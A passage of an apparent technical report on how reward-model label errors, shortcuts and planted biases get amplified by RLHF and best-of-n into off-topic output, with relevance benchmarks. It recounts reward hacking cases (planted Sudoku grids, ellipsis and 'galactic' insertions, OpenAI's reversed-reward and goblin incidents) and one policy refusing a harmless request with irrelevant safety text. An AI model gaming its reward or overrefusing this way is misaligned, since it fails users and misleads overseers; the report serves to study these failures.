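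In the toy model, a few pairs with an off-topic response would be enough to determine $a$. Suppose 1,000 pairs out of 100,000 set an on-topic response against an off-topic one of equal polish, and the labels favour the on-topic response in 990 of them. Then $a$ is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. However, only these 1,000 pairs affect $a$, so a small number of labelling errors can change it substantially. If 290 more labels, or 0.3% of the data set, favoured the off-topic response, $a$ would fall to 0.85, and an off-topic response with a one-point lead in polish would win.

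### What the pretrained model already represents

The obvious objection is that this argument does not imply that $a$ is small. If $a$ drops out of the loss, training on the labels neither raises nor lowers it. A reward model also starts as a language model already trained to predict what text comes next, which it could hardly do well without representing whether a reply fits a question. Training on preferences can then use that representation.

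Ordinary pairs also contain some information about relevance, because on-topic responses differ in how directly they answer. Suppose two equally polished responses have relevances of 1.0 and 0.9, and labellers choose the more relevant one 60% of the time. The score gap is then $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, which implies an $a$ of about 4. This weight also holds for large differences in relevance only if the effect of relevance is roughly linear, which the labels on ordinary pairs can't test.

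The objection has good experimental support. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs from HelpSteer2, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four prompts drawn at random from the rest of the data. Depending on the training run, the response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 87% to 98% of responses, compared with 20% expected by chance. They had added no mismatched responses to the training pairs, so much of this sensitivity to relevance probably came from the pretrained model.

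The strength of that sensitivity depended on the training method. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a wrong prompt lowered the larger model's scores by an average of 2.0 standard deviations. When the researchers trained the same base model to predict the human rating of each response, the drop was 2.8. So the fourth premise holds in a weaker form. Preference pairs only loosely determine how much weight a reward model gives to relevance, and the base model and training method also influence it.

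### When a shortcut and true quality move together

In the toy model, relevance has no measurable weight because it doesn't vary. Liu and colleagues analyse a different problem, in which true quality does vary but a shortcut varies along with it. They draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. It has these parts:

- $X$ is the prompt, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two responses.
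- $S$ is the contextual signal, meaning how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. Arrows run to it from the prompt and both responses.
- $A$ is the artifact, a summary of features such as length, bold type or a stock opening. Arrows run to it from the responses only.
- $C$ is the preference label. An arrow runs to it from $S$.

There may also be an arrow from $A$ to $C$, meaning that the artifact itself affects the label. A good reward model should behave as if this arrow were absent. According to Liu and colleagues' proposition, ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish a case with the arrow from one without it.

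Their proof needs only one case where the two worlds look alike. Leaving out a noise term, let the probability that the first response wins be

$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_S S + \beta_A A + \alpha)$$

If $\beta_A$ is 0, the artifact has no effect on the label. Now suppose the artifact tracks the signal perfectly, so that $A = kS + m$ for some constants $k$ and $m$. Then

$$\beta_S S + \alpha = (\beta_S - k)\,S + A + (\alpha - m)$$

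The artifact has a weight of 0 on the left side and 1 on the right, but both sides give the same probability for every pair. For example, if the better answer in every pair exceeds the other in length by exactly as much as in quality, a model that scores only length fits the labels as well as one that scores only quality. The two models give different results later, when they score an answer that is long but useless.

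The proposition proves only that this is possible in the extreme case of a perfect correlation, and the correlation in real data is well below that. If longer answers won 60% or even 80% of the time, length and quality would still disagree in many pairs, and with enough of these a model could separate the two. It would have to be able to measure quality, though, which is much harder than measuring length. The graph also combines relevance and every other prompt-dependent virtue in the single quantity $S$, so the proposition concerns shortcuts in general rather than off-topic responses in particular.

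Liu and colleagues tested the idea by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in their training data and to none of the rejected ones. After training, they added the same words to a random share of candidate responses and used the reward model for best-of-n sampling, with 8 or 64 candidates per prompt. The ordinary reward model picked candidates with the added opening more often than a model that had also trained on mismatched prompts and responses. The experiment measured a preference for an irrelevant feature and did not test whether the models favoured off-topic responses.

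The reward model in this experiment took the prompt and both responses as a single input and predicted which response was better. Mao and colleagues suggest that this design may reduce prompt-free preferences because the model processes all three texts together, but the planted opening shows that it does not eliminate them.

### Splitting the score into two parts

To measure how much of a score has nothing to do with the prompt, Mao and colleagues write it as a sum:

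$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{related}}(x,y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

The reward for a response is the sum of a prompt-free reward, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related reward, which makes up the rest. This definition alone doesn't determine the split, because adding 5 points to a response's prompt-free reward and subtracting 5 from its prompt-related reward under every prompt leaves the total unchanged. A further condition is needed to fix the split.

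Mao and colleagues state the condition for pairs of responses. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the gap between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ under prompt $x$, and $g$ for the prompt-free part of that gap. They require that, once $g$ has gone, the model has no overall preference between the two responses across prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - g)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average covers prompts that might have led to these two responses. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They look for splits in which the preference implied by the prompt-related part carries no information about the model's average preference across prompts. Among these, they choose one that leaves the prompt-related preference as uncertain as possible before the prompt is known.

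Raising $g$ always lowers the left side of the equation, from nearly 1 when $g$ is very low to nearly 0 when it is very high. So exactly one value of $g$ makes the left side equal one half, and a binary search can find it.

For example, let $y_1$ be the reply about wine and teeth and $y_2$ the salt-and-water reply about the shirt. Suppose all scores lie between −4 and 4, so that $g$ must lie between −8 and 8. Suppose also that $y_1$ trails by 1 point under the question about the shirt, leads by 2 under a question about sourdough, and leads by 5 under a question about teeth. With equal weight on the three prompts, the search goes like this:

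| Trial value of $g$ | Average of $\sigma(\Delta r - g)$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | Too high, so search between 0 and 8 |
| 4 | 0.29 | Too low, so search between 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Stop |

The reply about teeth therefore has a prompt-free advantage of 2 points. The prompt-related parts of the gap are −3, 0 and +3. For the question about the shirt, the 3-point penalty for answering the wrong question outweighs the 2-point advantage, so the right reply scores higher.

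Mao and colleagues show with an example that averaging a response's score over prompts, though simpler, can give a misleading prompt-free reward. Suppose one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 everywhere else. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. Passing the gap between the two responses' scores on each prompt through the logistic function before averaging prevents this, because no prompt can then contribute more than 1.

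The prompt-free gap is an estimate that depends on which prompts are chosen and how much weight each one gets. If the language model that wrote the responses is available, each prompt is weighted by the model's probability of giving those responses to it. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other prompts in the sample. In the example above, raising the weight of the shirt question from one third to 60% lowers the prompt-free gap from 2 points to about 0.3. If the original prompt had all the weight, the method would count the entire gap as prompt-free.

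The split also assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts, which need not be true. Mao and colleagues simulated a reward in which a prompt-dependent factor multiplied a response's length. Their method could not recover the true parts, although it still gave lower prompt-free gaps to most of the pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. Because of such inaccuracies, they use the split to choose training pairs and do not use the prompt-related part as a reward.

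Some prompt-free reward is justified, because a garbled sentence or a false claim about cotton makes a response worse under almost any prompt. The split cannot separate these sensible judgments from a bias toward longer responses.

In two experiments with altered data, prompt-free gaps grew during training. Both used a one-billion-parameter model and pairs from SHP. In the first, Mao and colleagues selected the pairs so that the chosen response was longer in 80% of them. With ordinary training, the prompt-related gap grew gradually, while the prompt-free gap in favour of longer responses grew much faster.

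In the second experiment, the model needed information from the prompt to predict the labels. Mao and colleagues copied half the pairs, reversed the labels on the copies, and added a sentence to the prompt that made the reversed label reasonable. If the original winner was longer, for instance, the new sentence was a request for as short a response as possible. A good reward model would have learned to change its ranking when the sentence appeared. With ordinary training, the prompt-free part dominated, and it strongly favoured the responses that had lost in the original data. This is strong evidence that a reward model can fail to use the prompt even when the labels depend on it. The evidence comes from one small model and artificial data, and the task was to follow an instruction about length, not to stay on topic.

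### Two tests that swap the prompts

Mao and colleagues also tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the data sets it was trained on. They kept each pair of responses, replaced the prompt with others from the same data set, and recalculated the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. The gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the model favoured the same response by about the same amount even when neither response had anything to do with the prompt. Mao and colleagues infer that the reward gap depends mainly on the responses.

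In the *Poolwise* experiments, by contrast, published reward models seem to take the prompt into account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly study how well reward models select good responses from a pool that spans many prompts, but they also substitute prompts as a diagnostic. They used six published reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score HelpSteer2 responses, pairing each response with its own prompt and with four random ones, as they did for their own small models. For five of the six, the response's own prompt gave the highest score for 94% to 99% of responses, and a wrong prompt lowered the score by an average of 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations. The reward model from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, was the least sensitive to the prompt, at 88% and 1.1 standard deviations.

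They also tried a harder version, in which the wrong prompts were three requests for something else on a related subject. In a check on this version, they report that the original prompt won for 94% to 97% of the real responses, where chance would be 25%. With the response replaced by a fixed line thanking the user for the question, the original prompt should have had no advantage, but it still won 43% of the time for one model and 47% for another. Part of those two models' apparent sensitivity to relevance therefore came from the prompts themselves. For the other four models, the result fell to chance.

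The toy model shows how both findings can be true. Add a term $c(x)$ for anything in the score that depends on the prompt alone. This term cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note. Each comparison then isolates a different part of the score:

| What the comparison holds fixed and what it changes | Score difference in the toy model |
|---|---|
| Two on-topic responses under their own prompt, as in training | $b$ × difference in polish |
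| The same two responses under an unrelated prompt, as in Mao and colleagues' test | $b$ × difference in polish |
| One response under its own prompt and an unrelated one, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test | $a$ + difference in $c$ |
| An on-topic and an off-topic response under the same prompt | $a$ + $b$ × difference in polish |

Under an unrelated prompt, both responses have a relevance of 0, so $a$ drops out just as it does when both have a relevance of 1. The gap in Mao and colleagues' test would therefore be the same whether $a$ was 0 or 100. Their result shows that features of the responses determined which of two equally relevant or equally irrelevant candidates scored higher, but not that an irrelevant response would beat a relevant one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test does measure $a$, and for random prompts the differences in $c$ largely average out. But it doesn't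 include the comparison in the last row, between a relevant response and a more polished irrelevant one, which is the one that matters to a user.

Real reward models don't exactly match the toy model, in which the gap between two responses' scores is the same under every unrelated prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured a similar quantity, how strongly the scores of responses to the same prompt followed their human ratings. With the right prompt, a rise of one standard deviation in rating went with a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in the Tulu 3 model's score. With random wrong prompts, the figure was 0.23, so most of the preference remained. For another of the six models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the figure fell from 0.40 to 0.13.

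On an older set of ratings, HelpSteer, three of the six models instead tended to give higher scores under a wrong prompt to the responses people had rated lower. This may be because a helpful answer is often more specific, and a specific answer fits the wrong question worse than a vague one does. Mao and colleagues' finding that gaps barely move, which they tested on only one reward model, may therefore be true of some models and not others.

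Two further studies confirm that the Skywork model's scores depend on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses that differ in style and writes a prompt to suit each one, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation to teenagers. A model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt at all would rank the same response first every time. The Skywork model averaged 70%, so its preferences changed to suit the prompt, though far from perfectly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the response the same and changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt. The Skywork model gave systematically higher rewards when the prompt described a white or male person, a difference unrelated to whether the response was on topic.

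The models were also less sensitive to relevance when the wrong prompt was close to the right one. For the five more sensitive models in the *Poolwise* experiments, the average drop in score was 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations with random prompts but 1.8 to 2.6 with the three related requests. When the alternative was a sub-question of the original prompt, only 69% to 79% of responses scored higher with the original. This is not necessarily a failure, because an answer to the full question may well answer the sub-question too. The related requests are better evidence about neighbouring answers (grade 2), and they suggest that such an answer needs a smaller advantage in polish to outscore an on-topic one than an unrelated answer does.

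## How optimisation turns a small reward error into off-topic output

A reward model that prefers a polished, off-topic reply about wine and teeth to the right answer about the shirt does little harm if the policy almost never writes about teeth. But policy training and best-of-n sampling both make high-scoring responses more common, so a fault that starts in one response out of a thousand can end up in a large share of them.

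### What a reward advantage is worth

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. It can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, so the best it can do is bring the last term to zero by matching $\pi^*$. In other words, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

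If every off-topic response scores $\Delta$ points more than every on-topic one, the odds of an off-topic response rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table applies this to a starting probability of 0.1%.

| Lead of the off-topic responses | Share at $\beta = 1$ | Share at $\beta = 0.5$ | Share at $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.0% | 29% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 points | 0.16% | 0.27% | 96% |
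| −0.5 points | 0.06% | 0.04% | under 0.00001% |

With a lead of 3 points, halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the multiplier from 20 to 403. The significance of a 3-point lead depends on the scale of the rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled rewards to have a variance of 1 across the starting model's responses, so 3 points would be three standard deviations. In the last column, which uses the $\beta$ from Malik and colleagues' main runs, a lead of half a point is enough for off-topic responses to take over.

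Pan and colleagues write that policy optimisation amplifies the errors a reward model learns from noisy labels. The formula supports this only for errors that rank the worse response higher. Purely random label flips shrink the penalty for irrelevance but don't reverse it, so optimisation still makes off-topic responses rarer, though more slowly.

Real training only approximates this optimum. A policy can't learn from a response it never samples, and a type of response with a probability of 0.1% appears only about once every two steps if each step samples 512 responses. The formula also assumes all off-topic responses get the same score, so it misses a further risk.

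*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version without that simplification. A type of response becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for that type than for the rest. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose on-topic responses all score 0 and 1% of responses are off-topic. Of these off-topic responses, 99% score −2, but the other 1% contain a stock phrase that raises their score to 4. The average off-topic score is −1.94, well below the on-topic score. At $\beta = 1$, optimisation reduces the off-topic share from 1% to 0.7%. At $\beta = 0.5$, where optimisation is stronger, the share rises to 23%, and nearly all of those responses contain the stock phrase. A developer who tested only $\beta = 1$ would conclude that training had improved relevance.

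Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they collected 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A response that agrees with a user's mistake is still on topic, so the test supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that it affects relevance.

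Best-of-n sampling amplifies in a different way. If a feature appears in a fraction $q$ of samples and the reward model always prefers it, the selected response has the feature unless all $n$ draws lack it:

$$P(\text{selected response has the feature}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5% and $n$ at 64, that probability is 96%. For the off-topic type that starts at 0.1%, best-of-64 raises the probability to only 6.2%. A response has to be drawn before it can be selected, so best-of-n can multiply its probability by at most $n$. Policy training doesn't have this limit, because it changes what the model writes.

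### Demonstrations on small text generators

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this effect in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, using models small enough that they could control exactly what was wrong with the reward. Their reward models rated single outputs instead of comparing pairs, but the next step was the usual reinforcement learning on the learned reward with a KL penalty.

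In their best-known experiment, the prompt contained the first 36 to 80 of the 81 numbers in a completed Sudoku grid, and the task was to write the rest. The reward model learned from a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Among the grids labelled valid, the researchers planted 500 invalid ones, or 0.05% of the data. These were the only grids that ended in 7.

The reward model had 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it was wrong about each of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, because every grid ending in 7 in its training data was labelled "valid". As in the laundry example, held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test data had the same concentrated fault.

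A generator that only imitated the positive examples completed 74.7% of grids correctly. With reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 out of 1 and about 85% of outputs ended in 7, but the share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout training. Pang and colleagues had chosen the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward on validation prompts. This is a natural choice, but when the reward is faulty, it also favours coefficients that let the generator exploit the fault.

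A variant with only correct labels also failed. Nearly all of its invalid grids happened to contain a repeated number among the last nine, so the reward model could reach 99.9% accuracy just by checking for repeats. Early in training, 92.8% of the outputs without repeats were invalid, yet these invalid outputs had an average reward of 0.98.

The same thing happened with real text. For Chinese-to-English translation, the reward model learned from expert annotations to predict whether each word was free of errors. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses in the data, so adding an ellipsis earned almost the maximum reward. The share of translations containing one rose above three quarters. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality based on overlap with reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, down from 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

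In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the annotated words and was free of errors in about 95% of its uses. A sentence about parents making a fuss on Facebook after a sports day became one in which parents could "conduct the campaign day". In a further run, the policy began to overuse "in accordance with".

The summariser failed because its reward data contained no very short summaries. It had to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and its reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two. A text that short makes no claim that could be unfaithful, and nothing in the data had marked it as unacceptable. Reward models become unpredictable outside their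 training data. In a Sudoku variant, a reward model trained only on grids ending in 1 accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending and 659 of 1,000 with other endings.

| Output after training | What was wrong with the reward data | Is the output off-topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku grids ending in 7 | Label error (systematic mislabelling) | No. The grids are wrong answers, although the 7 appears whatever the prompt |
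| Translations with extra ellipses | Selection bias | No. The ellipsis is an irrelevant feature |
| Translations built around "conduct" | Selection bias | Partly (grade 3). Some of the source's subject survives, next to content that was never in it |
| Summaries of one or two tokens | Missing coverage | Yes (grade 4) |

The experiment with label errors produced wrong answers, while the clearly off-topic output came from data with a gap in it. Pang and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not measure how easily they happen in practice.

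### Biased pairs and larger models

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a bias in the preference pairs used to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every sample that contained a list. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting, and labelled the list version as better. An unbiased labeller would have called these pairs ties.

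They then tested the reward model on 200 pairs of the same kind. Without the added pairs, it preferred the list version 51% of the time, close to chance. Adding about 100 biased pairs (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. Doubling that amount added only two more points. For bold type, 0.7% biased data raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

So few pairs were enough because, as in the toy model, a handful of pairs can set the weight of a feature that no other pairs test. Zhang and colleagues had removed every other sample with a list, and in Pang and colleagues' Sudoku data only mislabelled grids ended in 7. In ordinary data, where thousands of pairs include a list on one side, 500 biased pairs would have much less effect. Both experiments are therefore most informative about rare features of preference data, such as wholly off-topic responses.

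Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with the biased reward models. Policies trained with DPO used more lists and bold type, and the increase was larger with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to judge. After one round on 20,000 prompts, online DPO had produced about as much bias as offline DPO had on 60,000, and later rounds added more. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm, also ended with more bias than offline DPO. Online methods amplify the bias more because each round starts from responses that already contain more of the favoured feature. These experiments measured formatting, not relevance.

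Optimisation can make an irrelevant feature more common even if no one prefers it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied policies whose better responses also tended to contain an unrelated bias, such as promotion of a brand. Annotators chose those responses for their quality, but preference labels don't record reasons, so the reward model learned to favour the bias as well. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both made the bias much more common. Best-of-n sampling did so even with independent reward models that did not favour the bias, because the better responses were more likely to contain it. When the bias was nearly uncorrelated with quality, it did not spread.

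Hahm and colleagues created the correlation deliberately and leave open whether it arises in normal training. They measured how often the bias appeared, but not whether the responses still addressed the prompt. Unrequested brand promotion would count as an irrelevant insertion, so it is closer to grade 3 than lists are.

### Evidence that connects label errors to relevance

No published study appears to have measured how often a policy goes off topic after training on flipped preference labels. The closest is *Two Minds Better Than One (2025)*, which compares two policies trained by PPO, one on a reward model with clean labels and the other on a reward model with 30% of its labels flipped at random. On helpfulness prompts, the first policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the second had 48.7%. Late in training, the second policy's responses scored progressively lower on a separate reward model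 that stood in for a human expert.

The policy trained on noisy labels also moved further from the reference policy. Shrinking the score gaps acts like a larger $\beta$, which should have made the policy move less, so the random flips must have had another effect. One plausible explanation is that the noisy reward model relied more on shortcuts such as length, as Wu found when swapping labels in HH-RLHF. This would also explain how noise can harm a policy at a level that had only a modest effect on reward model accuracy in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

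An off-topic answer would usually lose a win-rate comparison, but so would a wrong or clumsy one, so the drop in win rate from 74.3% to 48.7% doesn't show which became more common. *When Human Preferences Flip* has the same limitation. It found that when flips depended on the content of the pair, DPO's performance fell quickly as the share of flips rose, but it also measured performance by accuracy and win rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling (2026)* describes uniform random flipping as the standard protocol, so most noise experiments leave out content-dependent errors, the kind most likely to matter for relevance.

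*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF (2025)* examines trained policies and reports that responses were less relevant to the prompt in most of its examples of reward hacking. In one, the model refused a harmless request and wrote irrelevant text about safety. In others, it padded its answers with a lot of unrelated information. The paper attributes these failures to policies overfitting to a preference for detail and caution. This is the most direct evidence that optimisation can make responses less relevant, but the printed examples are selected illustrations, and its explanation does not trace the preference back to particular labels.

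In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. After 200 training steps, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward kept rising throughout, while the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. The reward model did not score the model's reasoning, where the share of traces that mentioned the Reddit forum that had supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

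Baldo and colleagues counted the word "galactic" without grading relevance, and a story can contain the word and still fit its prompt. But when one theme appears under nearly every prompt, many of the stories have probably strayed from what was asked. Their second task, counselling conversations, produced more clearly off-topic output. In a multi-turn version, a language model used to search for exploitative patterns found replies that seemed to belong to a different conversation. They don't report how common these replies were under ordinary training. They also don't trace either problem to mislabelled pairs, and when they retrained the reward model on the patterns they had found, the policy moved to mostly different ones.

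*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes a reward model trained to predict which responses would get a "love" reaction from users. Friendly farewells had often received one, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reward had a moderate weight in training and to 2.8% when it had a larger one. At the larger weight, some responses said "bye" repeatedly. By the reweighting formula, a reward advantage of only 1.4 times $\beta$ is enough to raise the share from 0.72% to 2.8%. The users' reactions were probably sincere, in which case the reward model learned this shortcut from correct labels.

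### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an extreme case in which the error came from a bug rather than from labelling. During an experiment on continuing text in a positive tone, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the reversed reward favoured them, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

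Reversing the reward has the same effect as flipping every label, so the worst response gets the highest reward. OpenAI describes the output only as "maximally bad", but it was presumably off-topic for almost any passage the model had to continue.

The same account describes a labelling bias that optimisation amplified in the opposite direction. Busy labellers tended to pick summaries that copied sentences from the source, since copying is an easy sign of accuracy. Training on their choices cut the share of new sentences in the model's summaries of news articles from 91.7% to 2.5%, and the number of accurate summaries rose from 6 to 29 out of 30. The researchers thought that human-written summaries captured the overall message better. But amplifying a shortcut leads to off-topic output only if the shortcut itself favours off-topic text, and a copied sentence is at least about the right article.

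OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a second incident, from the past year, in which the company's models began often mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

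An audit of the training data pointed to the reward for sounding nerdy as the cause. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. The reweighting formula does not predict this because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under another. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. GPT‑5.5 was already in training, and had the same habit, by the time OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward.

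The company doesn't say whether human labels shaped the Nerdy reward, so the incident is evidence of amplification but not of mislabelling. Most of the goblins were figures of speech in answers that were otherwise on topic.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty is most effective against text that the reference policy would almost never write. Suppose a piece of gibberish starts with a probability of one in a trillion and has the same 3-point lead as before. At $\beta = 0.5$, its probability rises at most 403-fold, to about one in 2.5 billion. This is why over-optimised policies with a working penalty tend to produce fluent text.

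The penalty protects much less against fluent off-topic text. In the earlier example, raising the off-topic share from 0.1% to 29% at $\beta = 0.5$ adds 0.86 points to the average reward but only 0.69 points to the penalty, so the net score rises. The penalty also limits improvements equally. An unusually clear explanation that starts at 0.1% and deserves its 3-point lead also reaches 29%, and doubling $\beta$ to hold back the off-topic replies cuts both shares to 2%.

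Experiments suggest that this trade-off is hard to avoid by tuning. Pang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, in which a larger KL coefficient did not improve true quality at a given distance from the reference policy. It only changed how quickly the policy reached that distance.

A better reference policy would help more. If it went off topic once in a million responses rather than once in a thousand, the same lead at $\beta = 0.5$ would make 0.04% of responses off topic instead of 29%. But the reference policy may already have the fault. Pang and colleagues point out that models trained by imitation often give high probability to text that is too short or repetitive, and a penalty for moving away from such a model doesn't discourage either. In one of their German-to-English experiments, long translations became more repetitive as the reward rose, and a large KL coefficient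 did not solve this.

Some faults only show up across many responses. One story set in a galactic empire is unremarkable, but it is a problem when nearly every prompt leads to one. The standard divergence penalty is calculated for each prompt separately and then added up, so it doesn't measure how similar the answers to different prompts have become.

The protection weakens further if the reference policy changes during training. Zhang and colleagues replaced theirs after every round of online DPO, a practice that tends to improve results. In the idealised calculation, each round multiplies the odds of an off-topic response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, off-topic responses with a 3-point lead would go from 0.1% to 2% after one round, 29% after two and 89% after three, even though no single round looks aggressive.

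Correcting the reward reduces the need for a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues ran PPO without one, and training was more stable when they had suppressed preference labels that seemed wrong or ambiguous while training the reward model. They judged the resulting policies on helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test whether the answers stayed closer to the question.

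## Testing whether reward models recognise off-topic answers

In most preference pairs both responses address the prompt, so accuracy on ordinary test pairs is a poor measure of how a reward model treats off-topic answers. To test this, researchers have to construct pairs that contain one on-topic and one off-topic answer. The main benchmarks take the off-topic answer from a slightly different prompt rather than a random one.

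### How to build a test pair

A test can start with the question about getting a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt, rewritten so that it needs a different answer, such as "How do I dye a cotton shirt with red wine?" A strong model answers the new question with numbered steps: wash the shirt, simmer it in wine, leave it overnight and rinse it in cold water. A weaker model answers the original question with a sentence about cold water and salt. The reward model then scores both responses as answers to the original question, and it passes if it scores the weaker model's answer higher.

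The dyeing instructions are harder to reject than the sourdough reply because they mention red wine, cotton and cold water. A reward model that judges relevance mainly by subject would give them most of the credit for relevance. In the toy model, suppose relevance has a weight of 5, polish has a weight of 1, and each off-topic reply leads by 2 points of polish. The sourdough reply, with a relevance of 0, loses by 3 points. If the reward model gives the dyeing instructions a relevance of 0.7, they lose only 1.5 points for relevance and win by half a point overall.

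Zeng and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark, LLMBar, largely from pairs like this. Each of the 134 pairs in its Neighbor subset includes an answer to a similar prompt from the same data set, as described earlier. The 92 pairs in its GPTInst subset instead use answers to prompts that GPT-4 altered, often by swapping a phrase for a related one.

To keep only the difficult pairs, the researchers then showed each candidate pair to four judges based on ChatGPT, with the answers in both orders, and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They also checked the remaining pairs by hand, since an answer to a neighbouring prompt sometimes fits the original too. People found these pairs much easier than the judges had. Two experts who had not built the benchmark agreed on 57 of 60 pairs sampled from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which includes both subsets.

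In Neighbor pairs, the off-topic response tends to be better written, so a reward model that prefers it may give too little weight to relevance or too much to polish. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

A few tests don't require a rewritten prompt. Park and colleagues wrote 12 cases in which the prompt includes a text containing its own question or request. The wrong response addresses that embedded request and ignores the main instruction. For example, it might reply to a letter that the user wanted translated. Four reward models available in 2024 got between 5 and 8 of the 12 cases right. Twelve cases provide only weak evidence, but off-topic responses like these could easily occur in real use.

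### The Focus subset of RewardBench 2

Focus applies the same idea to 495 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues paired a normal answer with three answers to slightly altered versions of the prompt, as in the atomic-bomb example. The reward model passes only if it scores the normal answer higher than all three others, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

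The best reward model in the main results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4%, with 8 mistakes in 495. General-purpose models acting as judges did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.5%, Claude Opus 4 at 86.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 92.1%. All four models date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what current judges can do.

Gemini's low score probably doesn't reflect a general weakness, because it had the highest maths score of the leading models, at 89.8%. The way judges had to answer may partly explain the low score. Malik and colleagues had each judge either pick the best of the four responses or rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method gave the better result. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a tie for first place earned only partial credit.

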